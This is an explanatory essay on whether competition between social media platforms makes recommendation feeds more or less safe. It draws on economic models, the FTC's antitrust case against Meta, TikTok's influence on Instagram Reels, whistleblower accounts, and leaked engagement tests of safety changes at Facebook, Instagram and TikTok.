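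If platforms compete on a fixed price for the app and earn nothing from extra minutes, they set addictiveness to zero. Users may still be better off with a free and somewhat addictive app, and in one version of the model they always are. Acemoglu, Huttenlocher and colleagues (2024) are less favourable to advertising in *Online Business Models, Digital Ads, and User Welfare*. In their model, some users believe that digital ads are more informative than they are, so they buy too much, and their extra demand raises prices for everyone else. Competition between platforms doesn't remove this loss, because digital ads weaken that competition. But the loss comes from bad purchases, so it would occur even if the feed were perfectly safe.

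### How a rival's addictive feed changes a platform's best choice

An app can also make itself more addictive to avoid losing users. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) models an app that must decide how much revenue to give up today so that a user will come back tomorrow. One of its examples uses Instagram, with invented numbers.

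Suppose a user with a healthy interest in Instagram has a 60% chance of opening it on any day, and an addicted user has a 90% chance. Instagram normally earns 1 each time the user opens it. To get the user addicted, it has to show them its most appealing material once, which earns 6 less than usual. After that it again earns 1 per visit, but the user visits more often. Instagram values each day's revenue 5% less than the previous day's.

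Then Instagram's competitors make their own feeds more addictive. If the user skips Instagram for a day, they may get absorbed in another app, so the chance that they return the next day is only half what it was. Instagram's total expected revenue under each strategy is:

| | Keep user's interest healthy | Get user addicted |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' feeds are ordinary | 12.4 | 12.1 |
| Rivals' feeds are addictive | 9.4 | 10.7 |

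While rivals' feeds are ordinary, making the user addicted isn't worthwhile for Instagram, because someone who skips Monday will probably be back by Wednesday. Once rivals' feeds are addictive, a missed day can turn into a missed week, so Instagram does better by making sure the user rarely misses a day. If Instagram did nothing, the share of days on which the user opens it would fall in the long run from 60% to about 43%. By responding, Instagram raises the share to about 82%, which is higher than before its rivals changed their feeds.

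The same model also has a more optimistic reading. The app gives up revenue to make itself more appealing, which Calvano and colleagues suggest could mean showing fewer ads. In another of their examples, users who are harder to win back get a more satisfying app. The model shows that a rival's addictive feed can make it more valuable to hold on to users, but it doesn't establish whether the app will do so by treating them well or by making it hard to stop, because "interest" covers both.

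The effect also depends on how much people already use the app. If they rarely open it, a small improvement won't keep them away from rivals, and the app may do better to take what revenue it can. The pressure should therefore be greatest on apps that people open nearly every day. The competitors in this model don't respond to what Instagram does, so the model can't show where a series of such moves would end.

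### Why a better feed may not win users

Competition can make feeds safer only if people can find the better feed and move to it. *Competition, Alignment, and Equilibria in Digital Marketplaces* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Haghtalab, 2022) shows how a large platform can keep its users without offering the best feed.

Two platforms each choose an algorithm that learns what to recommend from users' responses. Each user then picks one platform and stays there. With only one user, competition works perfectly, since the platform with the better algorithm wins that user. With many users, a feed's quality also depends on how many other users' responses the algorithm can learn from.

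Suppose an established platform has everyone's data and offers a feed worth 8 to each user. A newcomer's algorithm would be worth 10 with the same data, but is worth only 6 to the first person who joins, because it has no other users' data to learn from. Everyone would gain if they all moved together, but they stay because anyone who moved alone would drop from 8 to 6. The established platform's feed could fall to a value of 6 before it lost anybody. The paper proves that any level of quality between these extremes (6 and 10 in this example) can last.

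Making platforms share their data removes the newcomer's disadvantage, but it also discourages experimentation. An algorithm learns by trying out recommendations that may turn out badly, and each user would rather they were tried on other people. When data is shared, a platform that experiments as much as it should loses users to one that experiments less and learns from its rival's results. In the cases Jagadeesan and colleagues analyze, users do better with shared data than in the worst outcome with separate data, but not as well as in the best one.

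This model isn't about safety, but if quality includes safety, it explains how a newcomer with a much safer feed could fail to attract anyone. It assumes that platforms want as many users as possible, that nobody splits their time between platforms, and that people judge correctly what a feed is worth to them. It also leaves out friends, who probably do more than data to keep people on an app.

People may also be unable to tell which feed is better. Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, imagine that each person has an AI agent that asks several platforms for recommendations and picks one. This should make switching almost effortless, but the platforms describe their own recommendations and can exaggerate.

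If the agent accepts the platforms' claims as true, there is an equilibrium in which every platform claims that its item is a perfect match. The claims are then useless, and the agent in effect chooses at random. The researchers solve this by having the agent record how far each platform's past claims exceeded what the person got and discount that platform's new claims by the same amount.

This works, but it takes time, because the agent learns only about the platforms it tries. Suppose a person's original platform is worth 0.5 per use, and they gain access to nineteen others. One is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing, but all of them claim to be worth 1. Over the first ten uses, the person gets an average of at most 0.15 per use, compared with 0.5 if they had stayed on the original platform. The number of uses needed before competition is sure to benefit the person grows in proportion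 to the number of platforms.

In simulated markets with 16 platforms, keeping records eventually made users better off than staying on the same platform, by an average of 0.048 on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third of users were still worse off. In a second set of simulations, based on Amazon product data, keeping records had no clear benefit on average, partly because the platforms didn't differ enough to make searching worthwhile.

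These agents have a much easier task than someone looking for a safe feed, because they learn the exact value of each item as soon as the person has used it. The companies behind Instagram and TikTok both say they take safety seriously, and a parent comparing the two may not be able to tell after a month of use which one does.

### The argument that monopoly lowers safety

Some antitrust scholars and enforcers think social media has too little competition. A company whose customers can't leave may raise its prices or, if its product is free, let quality decline, for example by collecting more data, showing more ads, or spending less on safety. In 2020 the economist Fiona Scott Morton and the lawyer David Dinielli applied this argument to Facebook, describing addictive content as "another reduction in quality that Facebook's market power allows" (quoted in Ichihashi and Kim).

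Rosenquist, Scott Morton and Weinstein (2022) argue in *Addictive Technology and Its Implications for Antitrust Enforcement* that making it easier for new companies to enter the market would increase the chance that some of them compete by being safer. Authorities judging a merger should therefore ask whether it would reduce variety or slow innovation in safety, because both matter as much as the number of companies.

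They also object to how courts measure harm. Antitrust lawyers commonly treat higher output as a sign that customers are benefiting, since people normally buy more of a product when it improves or gets cheaper. But people may use more of an addictive product because they can't stop, so a platform that defends a merger by pointing to rising use should have to show that the extra use benefited them.

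Day and Stemler (2020) make a related argument about Snapchat's streaks, which count the consecutive days two friends have sent each other pictures and disappear if either misses a day. They point out that enforcers already treat privacy as a benefit of competition. In their view, antitrust law should go further and protect "decisional privacy", roughly the freedom to make choices without being manipulated.

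Our game can represent this view if we change what happens when both feeds are engaging. In the earlier versions, some people left social media and each company earned 9. Suppose instead that people have nowhere else to go, so they stay and scroll for longer, and each company earns 11. If only one feed is safer, people move to it.

| | B safer | B engaging |
|---|---|---|
| A safer | 10, 10 | 11.5, 9.5 |
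| A engaging | 9.5, 11.5 | 11, 11 |

A company that owned both platforms would make both feeds engaging and earn 22. Two separate companies would each earn more with a safer feed, whatever the other did, so both would choose one and earn 10 each. Competition keeps the companies from choosing the less safe feeds that would earn them more, which is the reverse of the first game.

Meta is the obvious test case because the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to separate Instagram from Facebook, and lost in 2025. In *Digital Media Mergers*, Katz and Allcott (2025) fitted a model of the two apps to experimental data and used it to predict the effects of separating them. Experts in the case had disagreed about the direction of the effect on ads. One for the FTC argued that combining the apps had increased the number of ads people saw, while one for Meta argued that separating them would increase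 it.

The model's results support Meta's expert. People hardly reduce their time on the apps when they see more ads, and few who leave one of these apps move to the other, so the separated companies would have little reason to compete for users by showing fewer ads. They would instead compete harder for advertisers by selling more ads at lower prices. This would benefit advertisers at users' expense, and the total value of the apps to everyone would change by about 1% at most.

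This is evidence against the claim that more competitors always mean better quality, since most people would rather see fewer ads. It is much weaker evidence about safety, because the model leaves out addiction, the entry of new companies, and any incentive to improve people's experience in other ways. Katz and Allcott acknowledge that more ads might even reduce compulsive use a little by making the apps less enjoyable.

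### What each view predicts

The two views agree that time spent is a bad measure of how well a feed serves people. They disagree about what happens when competition increases or decreases:

| Event | If competition lowers safety | If monopoly lowers safety |
|---|---|---|
| A strong new rival appears | Established platforms rank more for engagement | Established platforms improve their feeds to keep users |
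| A major rival disappears | The pressure to maximize engagement eases | Feeds get worse, since users have fewer places to go |
| One platform makes its feed safer | It loses time to its rivals | It keeps its users or gains new ones |
| A law makes every feed safer | Profits hold up or rise | Profits fall |

Few real events will clearly favor one view over the other. When a new rival appears, established platforms are likely to copy its best features, which may be both more enjoyable and harder to put down. The result could then fit both views. It helps to know what a platform's own researchers expected a change to do, and whether the platform went ahead with changes they had warned about.

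Competition can make a company's platform safer in some ways and less safe in others at the same time, which a general answer about "safety" would miss. Parents worry about strangers contacting their children and can find out whether an app allows it, so platforms may compete to prevent harmful contact. The same platforms may compete just as hard to keep those children scrolling.

### What decides between them

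Competition affects safety through both how easily people can leave a platform and how easily they can shift time to another. Deleting Instagram may mean losing touch with friends, so few people do it, but spending ten more minutes on TikTok is easy. This combination is the worst for safety because a platform loses little by making its feed less safe, since people won't delete the app, and loses a lot by making it less engaging, since their minutes move elsewhere. Anything that makes it easier to leave altogether pushes platforms toward safer feeds. So does anything that makes people more likely to put the phone down than to open another app, because the time a platform cuts from its own sessions then doesn't go to a rival.

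Competition also makes feeds safer only if people can see the harm. Everyone can see a beheading video in their own feed, and newspapers will report it if enough people see it. But feeds are personal, so a parent can't tell from their own Facebook feed what their daughter sees on hers. A company that spends heavily on protecting teenagers may then look no different from one that spends the same money advertising its concern for them, in which case competition rewards the advertising.

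Competition is less likely to deter harm that takes a long time to show. Suppose that, in the version of the game where people leave unsafe feeds, they take some years to notice the harm. Until they do, a platform that switches to an engaging feed while its rival stays safer earns 12 a year. After that it earns 9.5, whereas staying safer would earn 10 a year throughout. If the company values each year's profit 10% less than the previous year's, switching is less profitable overall than staying safer if people notice within two years, but more profitable if they take three. If it discounts by 30% a year, as a manager who expects to change jobs soon might, switching is more profitable even if people take only one year to notice. Lost sleep and slipping grades may well take longer than that to appear, and people may take longer still to connect them with a particular app.

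Advertisers could push platforms toward safety when users don't notice a less safe feed or can't leave. In the first version of the game, both platforms would choose the safer feed if the engaging one cost them more than 2 in lost advertising. X's ad prices after 2022 suggest that advertisers' response may be weaker than that, or at least may not last. Platforms can also reassure advertisers without changing which posts people see, for instance by moving ads away from offensive posts, as X's software does. Advertisers also have no reason to object to compulsive use, since someone who watches inoffensive videos late into the night sees many ads.

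## How TikTok's growth changed Instagram, Facebook and YouTube

TikTok's arrival in the United States comes closest to a real test of these models, because a new company offered a feed that people found hard to stop using and the established platforms had to respond.

Much of what the public knows about how these platforms responded to TikTok comes from the antitrust case that the FTC lost against Meta in 2025. Judge James Boasberg heard more than six weeks of testimony and considered thousands of documents, many of them internal to Meta and its rivals. His opinion in *Federal Trade Commission v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025) covers whether Meta has a monopoly and barely touches on safety. But the argument that competition lowers safety depends on people moving their time from one app to another, and the opinion contains unusually good evidence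 on whether they do.

### From friends' posts to strangers' videos

When TikTok launched in the US in 2018, Facebook and Instagram still mainly showed people posts from friends and accounts they followed. TikTok's main feed, For You, instead picks short videos by predicting what each viewer will want to watch next, whoever made them. People spend more than 70% of their TikTok time on this feed. The app had 93 million monthly users in the US by September 2020 and more than 170 million at the start of 2025.

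Meta and YouTube copied TikTok's short-video format. Instagram added short videos called Reels in 2020, and Facebook followed in 2021. YouTube brought its version, Shorts, to the US in March 2021. TikTok has told Australian regulators that the three formats are "virtually — and deliberately — indistinguishable in function and user experience". YouTube had less to change than Meta, since it had always recommended videos by people the viewer didn't know. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, has said that the company worked Reels into every tab of the app.

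The table shows how Americans were using Meta's two apps in January 2025, and how that had changed in about two years.

| | Facebook | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time spent on friends' content | 17% | 7% |
| Change in that share | Down almost a quarter | Down more than a third |
| Change in the share of time spent on Reels | More than doubled | More than tripled |
| Friends' posts as a share of the main feed | Under 15% | 5% |

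TikTok was only one of six causes that Boasberg identified for Meta's move towards recommended video. Smartphone ownership rose from 35% of Americans in 2011 to 91% in 2024, and faster, cheaper mobile data let people watch videos anywhere. Recommenders got much better at finding videos each person would like. Friend lists filled up with people users no longer knew well. Users also stopped posting publicly and sent things to private groups instead. According to an internal Instagram presentation, ranking was unlikely to be the reason friends' posts were disappearing from feeds, because the company was running out of them to show. Meta would probably have made this move even without TikTok, though perhaps not as quickly or completely.

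The change matters for safety because the company now chooses more of what people see. People see a friend's vile post partly because they chose that friend, but a stranger's reaches them because the recommender picked it out of millions of alternatives. People also have a natural reason to stop once they have seen all their friends' posts, whereas strangers' videos never run out.

### What Reels did to the time people spent

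Meta measured the effect of Reels on Instagram by withholding it from some users. Compared with them, users who had Reels spent 48% more time on Instagram, opened it over 10% more often, and were about 5% less likely to stop using it. Mosseri testified that no other set of features had done as well in this kind of test in his 17 years at the company. A similar experiment on Facebook had similar results.

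Time spent rose far more than the number of visits, so most of the gain must have come from longer visits. If people opened the app 10% more often and spent 48% more time on it in total, each visit was about a third longer on average (1.48 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 1.35). We would expect longer visits both from a feed that people enjoy more and from one they struggle to stop watching.

Boasberg took the results as evidence that Meta was giving its customers what they wanted. People told Meta in surveys that they wanted to see more from their friends, but when Facebook raised or lowered the amount of friends' content by 20%, the time they spent barely changed, and the judge gave more weight to this behaviour than to the survey answers. Facebook's own researchers had warned about inferring what people want from what they click on, and this inference is least reliable for a product that people may use compulsively.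 The lower quitting rate is better evidence that people liked Reels, since a feature that only made the app harder to stop using would give some people a reason to delete it. But the effect on quitting was small compared with the increase in time spent.

Meta spent about $4 billion building and running Reels in 2024 and expected to spend about $4.5 billion in 2025. Meta also showed fewer ads on Reels than elsewhere, so at first it made less money when users spent time on Reels instead of the old feed. An internal TikTok document put the loss at 6% of Meta's advertising revenue in 2022. Meta's decision resembles the model of the Instagram user described earlier, in which it becomes worthwhile to give up revenue to keep users once rivals' feeds are more absorbing.

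Competition gave users a format that many of them liked, with few ads. The FTC argued that Meta kept ads low on Reels because of competition. Judge Boasberg thought it more likely that Meta was following its usual practice of getting people to use a new feature before adding many ads. Meta has already begun to put more ads on Reels, so that benefit may not last.

### Where the time goes

By 2021, according to Meta's own estimates, TikTok had cut the time that active users spent on Facebook by 4–7% and on Instagram by 4–5%. Those averages include many people who hadn't installed TikTok. Among Facebook users who had, the estimated loss was 17–26%. (Together, the two Facebook estimates imply that roughly a quarter of Facebook use came from people who also had TikTok.) Young adults had cut their time on Meta's apps by 11% in eighteen months, and according to a document for Meta's board, TikTok's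 growth was expected to cost the company $3 billion in advertising revenue.

Estimates like these can be wrong because the pandemic and many other changes happened at the same time. Outages and bans are more informative because they suddenly remove one app while leaving the others as they were.

| Event | Effect on other apps |
|---|---|
| YouTube goes down for 90 minutes, 2018 | Time on Facebook rises 7% |
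| India bans TikTok, 2020 | After nine months, time is up more than 60% on Facebook and 150% on Instagram |
| Meta's apps go down for several hours, October 2021 | TikTok gains the most time, then YouTube |
| TikTok goes offline in the US for about half a day, January 2025 | Time rises 58% or 72% on Instagram and 10% or 12% on Facebook, depending on the measure |

Use of these apps was growing in many places, so the Indian figures need a comparison. John List, an economist who testified for Meta, built a comparison group by combining several countries so that their earlier usage matched India's. In that group, time on Facebook didn't change and time on Instagram rose by about 25%, so the ban seems to have roughly doubled the time Indians spent on Instagram. Some of that increase may be due to Reels, which Instagram launched in India within days of the ban and about a month before the US launch.

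The American shutdown was much shorter, but it shows how the apps compete in their current form. Teenagers doubled their time on Instagram while TikTok was down. YouTube's analysts followed people who tried to open TikTok, found that it wasn't working, and opened another app within five minutes. These people spent the most time on Facebook, then Instagram, then YouTube.

Boasberg gave the most weight to an experiment that List ran with 6,000 people. List recorded their phone use for four weeks, then spent another four weeks paying some of them $4 for each hour they cut from Facebook or Instagram. Those who were paid reduced their use by about two-thirds. YouTube gained more of the freed time than any other app, but people already spent a lot of time on YouTube, so List divided each app's share of the freed time by its share of people's time before the payments began. If someone normally spends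 10% of their time on TikTok and then spends 27% of the time they take away from Instagram there, TikTok's ratio is 2.7. A ratio above 1 means that people turned to an app more than their habits would predict.

| App that gained time | People paid to use Facebook less | People paid to use Instagram less |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's other app | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| TikTok | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| YouTube | 2.1 | 2.5 |
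| Snapchat | 1.9 | 2.1 |

No other app stood out. A high ratio can represent only a little time. For example, an app that starts with 1% of someone's time and has a ratio of 4 gains 4% of the time they free up. Instagram's ratio of 4.0 is therefore compatible with Katz and Allcott's finding that few people who leave one of Meta's apps move to the other.

In *Measuring Substitution Patterns in the Attention Economy*, Aridor (2025) ran a similar test without the platforms' help. Software on participants' Android phones blocked either Instagram or YouTube and recorded how they used the time instead. Participants moved to several categories of app and also spent substantially more time on activities that didn't involve a screen.

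That last result limits how much we can blame on competition. Suppose a safer feed led someone to spend ten fewer minutes a day on Instagram, and six of those minutes went to TikTok and YouTube and four to cooking and sleep. If all the apps became safer at the same time, Instagram might keep most of the six minutes, but it would lose the other four even if it had no rivals.

The 2020 election study of newest-first feeds, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess et al., 2023), is harder to interpret. Users spent less time on the newest-first feeds, which shows that ranking increases the time people spend on Meta's apps, but we can't tell from this how much of that time a rival would get. The effects on safety were also mixed, as the newest-first feed contained less uncivil content on Facebook but more content from untrustworthy sources on both Facebook and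 Instagram.

A bigger gap is that hardly any of this evidence concerns a change in safety. Outages and bans remove an app altogether, and List's payments made an hour on it quite costly. A company deciding whether to demote the roof jump needs to know how people respond when their feed becomes very slightly duller, and they may do almost nothing. Facebook users who saw no ads spent only 7% more time there, though most people dislike ads. The closest evidence to a direct test is still the browser extension that hid toxic posts, which shifted only a little of people's time to other sites.

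Small losses still matter to these companies, however. Mosseri testified that Instagram normally fights for "basis points", or hundredths of a percent. Meta's witnesses also said that people were unlikely to quit Facebook or Instagram entirely, and that the apps competed with TikTok and YouTube for "marginal time". As we saw earlier, safety suffers most when platforms compete for the marginal time of users who are unlikely to quit.

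On November 18, 2025, Judge Boasberg ruled that Meta doesn't currently have monopoly power, given the competition from TikTok and YouTube (Congressional Research Service, 2025, *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms*). Meta had about 30% of the time people spent in the market as he defined it, or 54% by the FTC's figures with YouTube excluded. He didn't decide whether Meta had a monopoly in the years before TikTok, so we can't learn from the case whether its feeds were safer when it had weaker rivals.

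The FTC appealed. MediaPost's *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges* (2026) reported in August that Meta had urged the appeals court to reject the challenge, citing the small share of friends' posts in its feeds. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported Meta, according to Law360's *Chamber Says FTC's Meta Appeal Trying To 'Rewrite' Law*. The FTC was still pressing its case in early October (MediaPost, 2026, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*). The evidence of what people did when TikTok went offline would stand even if a reversal changed the legal definition of the market.

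### What former Meta staff told the BBC

The court record shows that TikTok put Meta under pressure. The claim that Meta responded by making its feeds less safe comes mainly from former employees who spoke to the BBC for its March 2026 documentary *Inside the Rage Machine*. MyJoyOnline republished the BBC's written report.

An engineer whom the BBC calls Tim worked on a team at Meta that tried to reduce the spread of borderline content, such as misogynistic posts and conspiracy theories. Senior managers then told the team to allow more of it so that Meta could compete with TikTok. According to Tim, the explanation was more or less that Meta's share price had fallen. Tim blamed a senior vice-president who, Tim believed, reported directly to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. Tim said people at the company had become "paranoid and reactive" and were looking for anything that might add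 2% or 3% to the next quarter's revenue.

If Tim is right, Meta in effect lowered λ, the penalty in the scoring formula, for these posts. It would have done so without notifying users or changing any published rule.

A former senior employee said that around the time Reels launched, Meta assigned 700 staff to expanding it while refusing its safety teams two child protection specialists and ten more people to work on elections. Facebook had bought Brandon Silverman's monitoring tool, CrowdTangle, in 2016, and he took part in some senior discussions in this period. He remembers safety teams struggling to hire a handful of people while another team announced that it had "just got 700 for Instagram Reels". Silverman said that Zuckerberg was "very paranoid" about competition and that no amount of money was too much when a threat appeared.

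The comparison is striking, but it counts only the staff added to each group, not the groups' total sizes. A company building a big new product will naturally hire more people for it than for existing teams. The refusals are harder to explain. Hiring twelve more people would have cost very little compared with hiring 700, so money is unlikely to have been the whole reason.

The most concrete evidence is an internal study that Matt Motyl, the former Meta researcher whose documents on outrage appeared earlier, gave to the BBC. It compared comments on Reels with comments on posts in the main Instagram feed. Prevalence on Reels was higher by:

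- 75% for bullying and harassment
- 19% for hate speech
- 7% for violence and incitement

Harmful comments were 75% more common on Reels than in the main feed, though some news reports have misread the 75% as extra engagement. If 40 of every 10,000 comments in the main feed were bullying, 70 of every 10,000 on Reels would be. The published extracts don't include the actual rates, so we can't tell how many people saw such comments.

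Moving people to Reels raises Instagram's average rate of bullying comments even if the rates in Reels and the main feed stay the same. With the invented rates above, Instagram would have 40 bullying comments per 10,000 if all comments were in the main feed, and 55 if half of them moved to Reels. Reels' share of time spent on Instagram has more than tripled since 2023, so even a modest difference between the two rates could have had a large effect on the overall rate.

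Motyl says that Meta launched Reels without sufficient safeguards and tried to move as quickly as possible, whatever the effect on users. Former staff also say the Reels team could hold up safety features. Meta denied the whistleblowers' claims. A spokesperson said the company has strict policies to protect users and has invested heavily in safety and security over the past decade. The spokesperson also pointed to Teen Accounts, which have built-in protections for younger users and tools for their parents.

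### Was TikTok the cause?

The claim that Meta deliberately loosened its treatment of borderline content rests on one anonymous engineer, whom the BBC calls Tim. The BBC published no memo or test result recording the decision and didn't say when it was made. Tim may have understood the instruction correctly but not the reasons for it, which he heard second-hand from management. Meta's internal documents and sworn testimony do confirm that executives believed TikTok was taking their users, expected it to cost the company billions, and reorganised their products in response. We can therefore be fairly confident about the motive, but much less confident that Meta acted on it in the way Tim describes.

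The study of comments is an internal document and so more reliable than a recollection, but it has a different weakness, which is that Reels differs from the main feed in several ways at once. People commenting on a stranger's video don't expect to see that person again, as they would after commenting on a friend's holiday photo. Reels may also have attracted younger users, and abuse-detection software may have been worse at handling a new format. Each of these differences could make comments nastier even at a company with no rivals. The figures fit this explanation quite well, since bullying, which depends heavily on how people treat each other, differed far more between the two than incitement did.

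But competition could still explain when Meta launched Reels, because a company under less pressure might have waited until its safeguards worked on the new format. Meta's holdout test, which compared similar people with and without Reels, could have shown how much harm the feature added, but the figures that came out at the trial cover only how much both groups used Instagram, not how much abuse they saw.

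Tim mentioned both TikTok and the share price, and the two are hard to separate. Meta's shares lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022, partly because of TikTok. But Apple had also restricted the tracking that Meta used to target ads, and investors disliked how much Meta was spending on virtual reality. Even a monopolist would be tempted to relax its penalties to increase engagement if its shares were falling for the other two reasons. If Meta relaxed its penalties in 2022, competition with TikTok was probably part of the cause, but we have no good way to tell how large a part.

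Politics may also explain the recent harmful material on Meta's apps. In January 2025, shortly before Donald Trump returned to the presidency, Meta loosened its rules on hateful posts and ended its fact-checking programme in the US. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, has since found that hateful comments on Facebook quadrupled, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*. The group is a longstanding critic of the platforms, and comments can change for many reasons. Still, TikTok had already been a powerful rival for years, so a sudden rise after 2025 is more likely to come from the new rules than from competition.

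The change in politics doesn't explain the older evidence. Motyl's experiments at Meta ended in 2023, so the comparison of comments almost certainly predates that change. Tim's story could be more recent, but a complaint about a falling share price fits 2022 much better than the next two years, when Meta's shares rose strongly.

If competition from TikTok makes platforms less safe, we should also see signs of it at YouTube and Snapchat, which lost users' time to TikTok too, but the evidence there is much weaker. Дневник's *ИНТЕРНИ ДОКУМЕНТИ ОТКРИВАЈУ YouTube НАМЕРНО задржава кориснике дуже на платформи* (2026), an article in a Serbian newspaper, reports that internal documents and court records show YouTube designing recommendations and autoplay to keep people watching as long as possible, often at the expense of young people's mental health. This is evidence that YouTube wants engagement,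 which it would want with or without TikTok. The trial record shows that YouTube tracked where TikTok's users went during the shutdown, but not that it relaxed any protection to attract them.

The public version of the ruling redacts most of the passage on Snap's own research. Boasberg describes the research as further evidence that people use TikTok in place of content from friends, so Snap evidently knew it faced the same competition. It is unknown whether Snap made its app less safe as a result.

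## How companies test what a safety change costs in engagement

Platforms can usually test a safety change before release to estimate how much it will reduce the time users spend on them. Most of the results stay confidential, but leaks and lawsuits have exposed several from Facebook, Instagram and TikTok.

### From proposal to launch

Suppose a safety team at a video app wants a larger penalty for clips like the roof jump. The team first writes a proposal explaining which posts the change will affect and what it should achieve. Then it runs an A/B test and checks the results against the company's guardrails. If the change passes, managers decide whether to approve it. If they do, engineers extend it to more users in stages, and may keep a holdout group on the old version.

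Suppose the test finds that the new penalty cuts views of harmful posts by 20% and time spent by 0.5%, but the guardrail allows a loss of only 0.1%. The team can drop the idea, ask for an exception, or weaken the penalty until it passes. If both effects shrink in proportion to the penalty, it will pass only at one-fifth strength or less. The table shows the result for an app whose users spend 50 minutes a day on it.

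| Version | Harmful views, per 10,000 before | Time lost per user per day | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full penalty | 8,000 | 15 seconds | No |
| One-fifth penalty | 9,600 | 3 seconds | Yes |

Compared with the full penalty, the guardrail keeps each user on the app 12 seconds longer per day but allows 1,600 more harmful views.

Real effects may not be proportional to the penalty's strength. If the time lost grows with the square of the strength, a version at about 45% strength passes the guardrail and cuts harmful views by 9%. A team can also look for a design that loses less time, such as penalizing only the posts that the software rates most likely to be harmful. So a guardrail can lead engineers to build better safety tools as well as weaker ones.

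Guardrails can miss harm that builds up over several launches because each launch is checked separately. If a guardrail lets a change raise harmful views by up to 1%, ten new features that each raise them by 0.9% will all pass, but together raise them by more than 9%. Small losses of engagement can add up in the same way, but they are easier to detect because every user contributes data on time spent every day. Harmful views are rare, so chance variation hides small increases in them. Comparing other users with a holdout group that gets none of the ten features would reveal the features' combined effect.

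An A/B test measures how much engagement a company loses when it changes its feed and its rivals don't, so it overstates the loss under a rule that binds every company. In the earlier Instagram example, six of every ten lost minutes went to other apps. With that split, the 0.5% loss here might fall to 0.2% if every app adopted the same penalty. A half-strength version would then pass, and harmful views would fall by 10% instead of 4%.

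Companies don't publish their guardrails. The State of Hawai‘i's *Complaint; Summons* (2025), from its lawsuit against TikTok, alleges that the company tracks use to the minute and strictly limits any change that could reduce it, including safety changes. This is only one side's account, but decisions at Facebook suggest that such limits can be very tight.

### Two decisions at Facebook

In 2020 Facebook asked users whether posts they had seen were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". Users were more likely to call a post bad for the world if it had reached a lot of people. Facebook's researchers trained a model to predict which posts users would call bad for the world, then tested a ranking that demoted those posts.

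As Kevin Roose, Mike Isaac and Sheera Frenkel reported in the New York Times that November, the demotion reduced how many of these posts people saw, but people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good except for the decrease in "sessions", the company's word for visits. The team then tried a weaker demotion that covered a larger set of posts. This left more objectionable material in the feed than the first version, but neither visits nor time spent fell, and Facebook approved it.

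The newspaper reported which way each measure moved but not how far, so we can't calculate how many harmful views Facebook accepted for each visit it kept. The approved version was still better than no demotion. There could also have been good reasons to prefer a weaker demotion, since people may call a post bad for the world just because it comes from the other political side. But the summary gave the loss of visits as the reason for trying a different approach, which suggests that Facebook was willing to lose almost no visits.

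The second decision concerned meaningful social interactions (MSI), Facebook's ranking goal since 2018. Besides the viewer's own response, the system predicted how much activity would follow if the viewer reshared a post and other people then reshared it. Facebook's data scientists found that this prediction favoured posts that travel through long chains of strangers, which were more likely to be false or divisive. In early tests, reducing the prediction's role for posts about civic issues and health slowed the spread of false ones, and Facebook made that change in the spring of 2020.

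Staff then proposed extending the change to other subjects. Mark Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but wouldn't launch it "if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to an employee's account that Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz quoted in their September 2021 Wall Street Journal report on the documents. Facebook didn't extend the change broadly at the time. In August 2021 it said it was gradually giving less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, told the newspaper that people will find ways to exploit any such system, and that Facebook had a team to find and reduce the damage.

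Using MSI as the guardrail made this proposal very hard to approve. The complaint was that MSI counted activity that Facebook shouldn't want, such as long chains of people resharing a false story. If 3% of all MSI came from those chains, ending them would cut MSI by 3% and fail a guardrail that allowed no drop, even if users lost nothing they valued.

### What private accounts would have cost Instagram

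Companies run the same kind of test on protections against harmful contact. Only followers approved by the owner can see a private Instagram account's posts. Around 2019, Meta's researchers recommended that teenagers' accounts be private by default, to make it harder for adult strangers to reach them.

In Time in November 2025, Charlotte Alter described what happened next, drawing on a newly public brief by the plaintiffs suing Meta. According to the brief, Meta asked its growth team to study the idea, and by 2020 the team had estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly teenage users a year. The brief also says the change would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day. Several other teams, including policy, legal and wellbeing, recommended it, but Meta didn't launch it that year.

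The two estimates imply that Meta could have prevented about 1,300 unwanted interactions for each teenage user it expected to lose (5.4 million × 365 ÷ 1.5 million). An unwanted interaction can be anything from a tiresome follow request to an approach by a predator, so the ratio doesn't measure how much serious harm the change would have prevented. Both estimates come from Meta documents that the plaintiffs selected. Meta says the plaintiffs rely on cherry-picked quotations and misinformed opinions.

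TikTok made under-16s' accounts private in January 2021. Instagram began making new accounts private by default for users under 16 that July, and extended the setting to teenagers already on the app with Teen Accounts in 2024. The platforms may have been competing on protections parents can see, but a simpler possible explanation is that both companies had to prepare for Britain's new code on children's data, which was due to take full effect in September 2021.

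### A time limit that barely changed time spent

A safety feature can also pass an engagement guardrail because it does very little. TikTok introduced a prompt that appears by default after a teenager has used the app for 60 minutes in a day. In tests, average use fell 1.4%, from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

The figures became public because Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok was faultily redacted, and a reporter could read the hidden text by copying and pasting it. Allyn, Goodman and Kerr (2024) reported in *States probed TikTok for years* that TikTok judged the prompt by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". One project manager wrote, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." Teenagers can also enter a passcode to keep watching past the limit (The Washington Times, 2024).

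Before TikTok released the prompt, it had nearly failed in testing by the measure most parents would choose. An average can hide a larger benefit for a few people, and a prompt that helped one teenager in fifty get an extra hour of sleep might be worth having. But according to Kentucky's complaint, TikTok didn't return to the issue after seeing the results. An executive said that another feature, videos encouraging people to take a break, was useful as a talking point with policymakers but "not altogether effective".

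TikTok's spokesman, Alex Haurek, replied that the complaint "cherry-picks misleading quotes and takes outdated documents out of context". He also said the company had introduced screen-time limits voluntarily.

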